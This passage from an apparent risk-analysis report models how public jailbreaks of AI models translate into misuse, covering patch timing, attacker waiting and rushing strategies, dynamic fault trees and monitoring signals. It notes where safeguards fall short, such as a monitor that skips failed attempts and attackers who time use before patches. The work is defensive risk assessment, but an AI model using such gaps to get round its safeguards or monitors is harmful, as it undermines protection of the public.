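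Bilge and Dumitraş measured a surge in attacks on software flaws after disclosure, which suggests the same thing. But some of those attackers may have switched from other methods, so the surge doesn't show how much the total number of attacks rose.

The assumption is safer for crimes that depend on rare motives or scarce materials, such as releasing a pathogen, because a jailbreak provides neither the motive nor a laboratory. For phishing or simple fraud, an analyst should make the number of attempts depend on whether a jailbreak is public, and test what happens if many attackers start at the same time.

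### Harms that take only days

Some crimes need much less than a month of help from an AI model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They leave such threats as an open question.

Their developer does have a faster defence, which is to add newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for its model and classifiers and update both every 24 hours. To test whether this works, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different tester. The developer can then observe many patches without waiting for many discoveries. It patches after 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first, because experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

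Daily patching would stop many crimes that take several days. Suppose an attacker needs five days of access. If a jailbreak spreads at a steady rate and is patched after ten days, the half of attackers who get it in the first five days have time to finish. If it is patched after one day, nobody has time to finish unless they can switch to another jailbreak.

The time average understates an attacker's chances when a crime needs only one answer, because the attacker can wait for a working jailbreak. It assumes that attackers turn up at random moments and use whatever is available, which gives them a 10% chance of finding a working jailbreak when four a year last ten days each. An attacker willing to wait a year has a 98% chance of seeing at least one (1 − e⁻⁴). If patches take one day and only 10% of attackers hear of each jailbreak in time, the chance is still 33%. Together, these two changes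 cut a patient attacker's chances about threefold, compared with about a hundredfold for attackers who turn up at random.

For this kind of harm, the number of jailbreaks that become public matters more than how long they last. Safeguards that a copied prompt doesn't bypass, such as identity checks, also help more than faster patching.

### Choosing a method

A static model with a time-averaged success rate is enough when an analyst wants the expected number of successes, each attempt is short compared with the exposure window, and attackers don't time their attempts to match the window. Routine phishing may come close to meeting these conditions. The rates also have to stay fairly steady over the period. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference*, a set of course notes on reliability, gives a similar condition for hardware, where static models apply only if components' reliability stays practically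 constant during the mission.

Simulation is better when attempts take weeks, when a release changes how many people attack, or when the developer's response depends on what it sees. The invented example has all these features if attackers rush to act before the patch. A single average success rate could not represent both the steady year and the rush.

A dynamic fault tree falls between the two. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, it can represent the order in which failures happen. A priority-AND gate passes a failure upward only if the events below it happen in a particular sequence. An analyst could use one to model an attacker who must get all the necessary answers before the developer issues a patch. Another kind of gate lets a single trigger disable several parts at once, so a public jailbreak could disable the three text filters but not the identity check.

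The calculation usually treats the system as moving between states at set rates. Suppose an attacker with a working jailbreak needs an average of five days to finish, the developer needs an average of ten to patch it, and both times vary at random in the simplest way, with a constant chance of finishing each day. The chance that the attacker finishes first is

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/10) = 2/3

If the average patch takes one day, the attacker's chance of winning falls to one in six. If the times were fixed, the attacker would always win against a ten-day patch and never against a one-day patch. Both versions have the same averages, so the analyst also needs some idea of how much the times vary.

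Dynamic fault trees work well for a few events whose order decides the outcome, but they become unwieldy for tracking individual attackers. If each of twenty people may or may not have the jailbreak, there are more than a million possible states. Murray and colleagues mention this problem for this family of methods. A simulation can follow thousands of attackers without listing every combination.

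A reasonable approach is to start with the static average and check it against a small simulation. If the two give similar answers across plausible inputs, the static average is the better choice because it is easier to explain and update. If they differ by a factor of 17, as they might with a rush of attackers, the static average isn't safe to use.

### When to estimate again

Any of these models goes out of date when its inputs change. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted analysts to record the evidence behind each assumption and their confidence in it, so that they could tell which estimates to revisit when new information arrived. They suggested watching threat reports, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems. An update might be needed after the release of a much more capable AI model, new test results or a previously unseen kind of attack.

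The number of shared jailbreaks that become public is the most direct signal. If an analyst expects four a year, there is a 72% chance of seeing none in a given month, so a quiet month is little reason to lower the estimate. Seeing three or more in a month would have only about a 0.5% chance at that rate, and would be a good reason to raise the estimate immediately.

A patch that takes much longer than expected should also prompt a new estimate, since exposure can rise with the square of the delay. A reworded version that works after the patch should prompt one too, because the method's exposure window hasn't closed. The developer can track spread by counting how many new accounts send prompts from the same family each day. If the count jumps on the first day, a model that assumes a slow logistic start is wrong.

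Automatic monitoring can supply some of these counts, but with gaps. To limit costs, the active monitoring system that Piet and colleagues tested skips prompts that don't produce a harmful answer, so it will probably miss failed attempts, which could have warned the developer that people were getting close to a working jailbreak.

Prices are another useful signal. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. If the price of a jailbreak fell from $50,000 to $500, many more attackers could afford it, even if nobody had posted it publicly and the number of known jailbreaks hadn't changed.
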